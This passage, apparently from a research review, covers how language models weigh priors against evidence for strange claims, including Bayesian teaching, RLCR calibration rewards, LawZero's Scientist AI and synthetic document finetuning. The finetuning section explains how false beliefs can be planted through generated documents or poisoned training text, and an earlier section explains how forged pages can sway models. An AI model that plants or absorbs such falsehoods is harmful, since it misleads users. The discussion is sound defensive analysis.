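Bayes' rule sets both exponents to one. An α below one means neglecting the base rate, and a β below one means learning too little from the evidence. It would help to estimate β separately for plausible and odd claims. If β is lower for the odd claims, the model is discounting evidence because of the claim it supports.

If researchers checked calibration separately for true odd claims, a model would need 100% confidence in every one to score perfectly, which no reasoner could justify. They have to group claims by things the model can see, such as plausibility and the apparent strength of the evidence, as the rows of the table do. They can then use the truth of each claim to count how many true claims the model rejects and how many false ones it accepts. With strong evidence, a model with a prior weight of 2 rejects all 100 true odd claims,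 while a model with a weight of 0.5 accepts 99 of them, along with 99 false ones.

Researchers know the exact prior and likelihoods only in invented worlds, such as the one with the fictional proteins. For that world, Filbry and colleagues chose a score that penalises a model for discarding a hypothesis too early. If the correct probability is 1%, their score penalises an answer of zero about 26 times as heavily as an answer of 2%, while the Brier score treats the two errors as equal. A full test would also need real claims in ordinary prose, along with clumsy rewordings that should not change the model's verdict.

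### Training on documents that contradict memory

One early method was to train models on documents that conflict with what they have memorised. For DisentQA, published in 2022, Ella Neeman and colleagues took questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They made copies in which a different answer replaced the right one in the passage, and other copies in which the passage was empty or irrelevant. They trained a model to give two answers to every question, one from the passage and one from memory. If the passage didn't contain an answer, the model had to report that.

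The training made models more robust when a passage conflicted with their memory, and it let readers see the conflict. But the models gave no probabilities for the two answers, so readers still had to decide which to believe.

Daliang Li and colleagues at Google also published a method in 2022 that trains models to follow a relevant passage even when it contradicts their memory, and to ignore an irrelevant one. Context-DPO, a 2024 method by Baolong Bi and colleagues, instead uses pairs of responses in which the preferred response follows an altered passage and the rejected one follows the model's memory.

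All this trains a model to read well, but it is flawed as training in judging truth because the relevant passage is always right by definition. A model that learns to trust the passage too much will push α towards zero and β far above one, and the prior weights that Kawada and Kellis measured were already too low.

Training a model on dependable passages also makes fabricated documents more effective at persuading it. For example, a false claim might have prior odds of 1 to 999 and a forged web page supporting it. A model that gives the page a likelihood ratio of 10 would assign the claim a probability of about 1%. If training raises that ratio to 10,000, the same page would bring the probability to about 91%.

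Developers could include wrong passages in the training set and reward the model for reaching the correct posterior instead of agreeing with the passage. The model would then learn which features go with reliable pages. Forgers can copy some of those features, such as a sober tone or a list of references, and can quickly write many pages. Training therefore has to favour features that are hard to fake, such as publication by several established news organisations.

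### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Another approach is to show a model many examples of correct updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models act as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price, drawn from 624 possible sets. Qiu and colleagues wrote a program that starts with all 624 sets equally probable and applies Bayes' rule after each of the user's choices.

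The researchers made two training sets. In the first, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the second, it recommended the program's best guess, which was often wrong, especially in early rounds. They trained three fairly small models to reproduce the recommendations in each set. The table shows how often the models picked the right flight after one round and after five.

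| | Original model | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Guessing would score 33%, and the program itself scored 58% and then 81%. The original models learned almost nothing from the user's choices.

The model learned more from wrong guesses than from right answers. In early rounds, the right answer depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, so there is no rule for the model to learn, whereas the program's guess depends only on information the model has also seen. With unlimited examples, right answers should work as well, because the best possible prediction of the user's choice is the Bayesian one, but they are much noisier training data.

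The skill carried over to other tasks. In the last round of a similar task about hotels, the models trained on Bayesian guesses scored 59% to 66%, while those trained on right answers scored 48% to 56%. On a shopping site with real products, the first group scored 69% to 73% and the second scored 61% to 66%.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the training had changed inside the Gemma model. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the version trained on right answers 69%. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either version. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed with the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice over its third, as a slightly inaccurate Bayesian would.

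Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to read each version's beliefs about the user from its activations, and computed the recommendations those beliefs implied. For the version trained on Bayesian guesses, the computed recommendations were about as good as the model's own. The version trained on right answers held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Inserting the Bayesian-trained version's beliefs into it improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the Bayesian-trained version. So training on Bayesian guesses had improved both the model's beliefs and its use of them, though intervening on the beliefs only partly controlled its recommendations.

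The flight task leaves out most of what makes strange claims difficult to judge. Every set of preferences has the same prior probability, so the model never has to accept a conclusion it had good reason to doubt. Qiu and colleagues report that other priors for the program worked about as well. But a test of whether models can separate surprise from support would need hypotheses with prior probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or less, and witnesses who sometimes lie.

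A Bayesian teacher also depends on its assumptions about the evidence. When 500 people replaced the simulated users, all the assistants did worse, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. The trained models handled this mismatch better than the Bayesian program that had taught them. Before training, the models made good first guesses about real people, who tend to like cheap flights, but didn't adapt to each person.

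A student model can imitate its teacher accurately even when the teacher performs poorly. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), one teacher was an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In a task about film preferences, it chose the most informative question only 0.2% of the time and opened with the same pair of films in 38% of conversations. The students that copied it had the lowest prediction error of all, because such a repetitive teacher is easy to predict.

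Cheng and colleagues show that developers can train an updating rule more directly. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make small models follow specified rules when judging evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The error in the models' stated beliefs fell by 26.5% in settings the models hadn't been trained on. The aim was to simulate people with various biases, and the rules included Grether's formula with exponents other than one. The same technique could therefore train a model to give its prior normal weight, double weight or almost none.

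### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and confidence doesn't matter. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q along with its answer, and subtract a Brier penalty. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

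reward = c − (q − c)²

They call the method RLCR and prove that it rewards both accuracy and honesty. The reason is easy to see from the average reward. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model gets 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, and any other confidence lowers the reward. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

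A Brier penalty without the point for correctness would fail, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one can fail too. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0. Under RLCR, the first answer earns 0.25 on average and the second earns 0.

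Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, which covered subjects including trivia, science and mathematics.

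| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The improvement on HotpotQA is large and came with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other collections, the error of 0.21 is the lowest in the table but still high. When the model gave several conflicting answers to one of these questions, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

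For strange claims, how often the penalty applies matters more than its size. In the test described earlier, the right probability for odd claims with strong support is 50%. A model that gives them 1% loses 0.24 points each time, which is a large penalty. But only 198 of the test's 40,000 cases are of this kind, so the average loss across the test is about 0.001 points. If developers look only at the total, training could easily leave the mistake in place while improving everything else.

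### Finding strange claims with known answers

Developers could add more such cases, but they need known answers to compute rewards, and odd claims known to be true are scarce. If one odd claim in 1,000 is true, a set of odd claims as large as Damani and colleagues' training set would contain about 20 true ones.

Oversampling surprising claims that are true teaches a model to overestimate how often such claims are true. If half of the surprising claims in training are true, but only one in 1,000 is true when people use the model, its odds will be 999 times too high. Dividing the final odds by 999 would correct this, provided that the true and false examples are each a random sample of such claims.

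The history of science doesn't offer a random sample of surprising claims. Quasicrystals are in the answer key because Shechtman eventually prevailed over his critics. An anomaly that scientists still wrongly dismiss would be missing from the key or, worse, marked false, in which case the model would be rewarded for dismissing it. Famous cases are also flawed because the model has already read how they ended.

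News from after the training cutoff is a better source of answers. It supplies many true surprises every month, and whether they happened doesn't depend on how plausible they seemed. Events also resolve forecasting questions, computers can check formal proofs, and replications settle at least some disputed experiments. Developers can invent as many worlds with rare truths as the training needs, but the flight experiments are only modest evidence that a skill learned in such a world would carry over to a surprising chemistry paper.

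### Recording who said what

The methods so far start from a model that has already learned to predict text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes changing the text that the model learns from. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI, and his proposal for training it directly addresses the difference between likely and true claims.

Ordinary training treats "Newton has an apple" as a string to predict. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* contrasts that sentence with a record that Newton said "I have an apple" in 1666, which can be true even if Newton had no apple.

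Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how this would work:

1. A program converts every source into statements. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code become plain statements of fact. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a certain person or publication asserted something, with the date and other context.
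2. For each record that someone asserted X, training adds a hidden variable, "X is true". The model never observes its value.
3. The model, called the Predictor, learns to assign probabilities to the hidden variables according to how well they explain the records and the facts together.
4. A user who asks about X in the plain factual form gets the probability that X is true. Asking whether someone would say X is a different question with its own answer.

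Bengio intends the conversion to apply to far more than scientific data. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he calls it a "truthification pipeline" and says it would take in the same data companies use to train current models.

Under the proposal, a model might learn to assign the proverb that lightning never strikes the same place twice a high probability as text but a low probability of being true. A thousand web pages that repeat the proverb would become a thousand true records of what those pages say. The hidden variable "lightning never strikes twice" could explain these records, but so could copying, and only copying is also consistent with the repeated strikes measured on the Empire State Building. Because the records include sources and dates, a model could also learn which sources tend to be wrong about which subjects, information that Hume's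 maxim left out.

The proposal depends first on how the data is labelled. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for the labelling but don't provide a finished algorithm. They want it to be cautious and to record ordinary sources as assertions by default. A forged web page would then enter the data as something its author said, which is an improvement. But a forged measurement could still enter as a fact, and the argument assumes that nobody has manipulated the observations.

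A harder problem is that the hidden variables may not mean what their labels suggest. Outside mathematics and measurement, the training data consist almost entirely of assertions. A variable labelled "X is true" might come to represent "sources like these agree on X", because agreement also explains the assertions well. Bengio and colleagues reply that facts give simpler explanations, since a single fact can account for what many different sources assert. They concede that this assumption needs to be tested experimentally.

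The toy model that Ravfogel and colleagues built is somewhat encouraging because it learned to infer whether a text was truthful without any labels, but "truthful" here meant only that the text agreed with the most common claims. Measurements can show whether a common claim about lightning is true, but testimony may be the only evidence about a disputed conversation in 1666.

Bengio and colleagues also say that an honest Predictor can be mistaken. Its target is the posterior that the data and the prior justify, so it would be wrong about a true anomaly that the data don't yet support, even though its estimate would be justified.

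LawZero has not yet demonstrated the system. Its plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*, says the assumptions "would benefit from empirical stress-testing". In July, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. A useful early experiment would be to train two models on the same text, one with source labels and one without, and compare them on popular falsehoods and unpopular truths.

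### Planting facts

Developers can also try to add a new fact to a model after its main training. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes many articles, reports and other texts that take the fact for granted, and the developer trains the target model on them.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply such facts take hold. They planted false claims in a model and checked whether it used them in related problems several steps away, whether it kept them when challenged, and whether they resembled normally learned knowledge when measured with probes. Claims planted through synthetic documents often passed all three tests, while claims stated in a prompt or inserted by editing the model's weights did not. The main exception was claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world, which the model gave up more easily and which probes could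 distinguish from genuine knowledge.

This pattern is sensible up to a point, because a claim that conflicts with a great deal of other knowledge should be harder to establish. It suggests that a developer could use the method to teach a model about most events after its training cutoff, since a new president or a military raid contradicts no law of nature. A discovery that overturned something basic would be the hardest to teach, even if it were true.

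But planting a fact is different from giving evidence for it. The documents count as one source, whether there are ten or 40,000. Training on them raises the claim's probability without leaving a record of why. If the claim later turns out to be false, the model has no report to re-examine, and the developer has to train it again. The method also works on plausible falsehoods, which Slocum and colleagues used to test it. Anyone who can slip enough text into a model's training data may therefore be able to plant falsehoods too.

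Retrieval avoids these problems because the source stays visible and can be checked or withdrawn. Planted facts could still be useful as background. A model that already knows roughly what happened in the year after its cutoff would start from better priors when reading today's news, and developers wouldn't have to rely on system prompt notices. The model should still check the reports on any particular disputed claim.

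### Reporting the prior and the support separately

A final approach is to train or instruct a model to show its calculation. Before it receives the evidence, the model states its prior and the past cases it is based on. It then estimates how often this source would produce this report if the claim were true and if it were false, and then gives the posterior.

A program can check whether the probabilities a model states are consistent. If a model states a prior of 1 in 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 99 and a posterior of 1%, the posterior is too low, because the prior and likelihood ratio imply about 9%. The model has probably counted the claim's improbability twice.

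The check won't detect a model that counts a claim's low prior a second time by lowering the likelihood ratio, for example by stating 10 instead of 99 because the claim sounded strange. Researchers can look for this by attributing a strange claim and an ordinary one to the same source and comparing the model's ratios. The ratios may differ for a good reason, for example if the source profits from strange stories. If the model can't give such a reason, surprise is probably lowering its estimate of support.

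The steps a model shows may not produce its answer. Kawada and Kellis found that when they altered a model's answer by intervening inside the model, its stated verdict can change to match. A stated likelihood ratio could be a similar rationalisation. Researchers could test this by changing the ratio partway through a response and letting the model continue. If the model uses the ratio to reach its answer, multiplying the ratio by ten should multiply the posterior odds by ten.

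Letting a program compute the posterior would be safer, because the stated steps would then necessarily determine the answer. Qiu and colleagues tried something like this with the flights by asking models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and calculating the recommendation from those ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation directly. Zyskind's method of building a reply from the model's own verdicts follows the same principle, as does letting a model run code.

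Damani and colleagues' experiments suggest that RLCR's reward improved calibration more than written analysis of uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

Their tests didn't require models to give a prior and a likelihood ratio separately, and nobody knows how well current models can estimate the likelihood ratio. It is harder to estimate than the prior because it requires knowing how a source goes wrong. Even a rough estimate would be useful to a reader who knows more than the model. Someone who has heard the morning news can replace a prior that dates from the training cutoff and keep the model's assessment of the reports. When a model simply denied that Maduro had been captured, users had no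 figure to correct.
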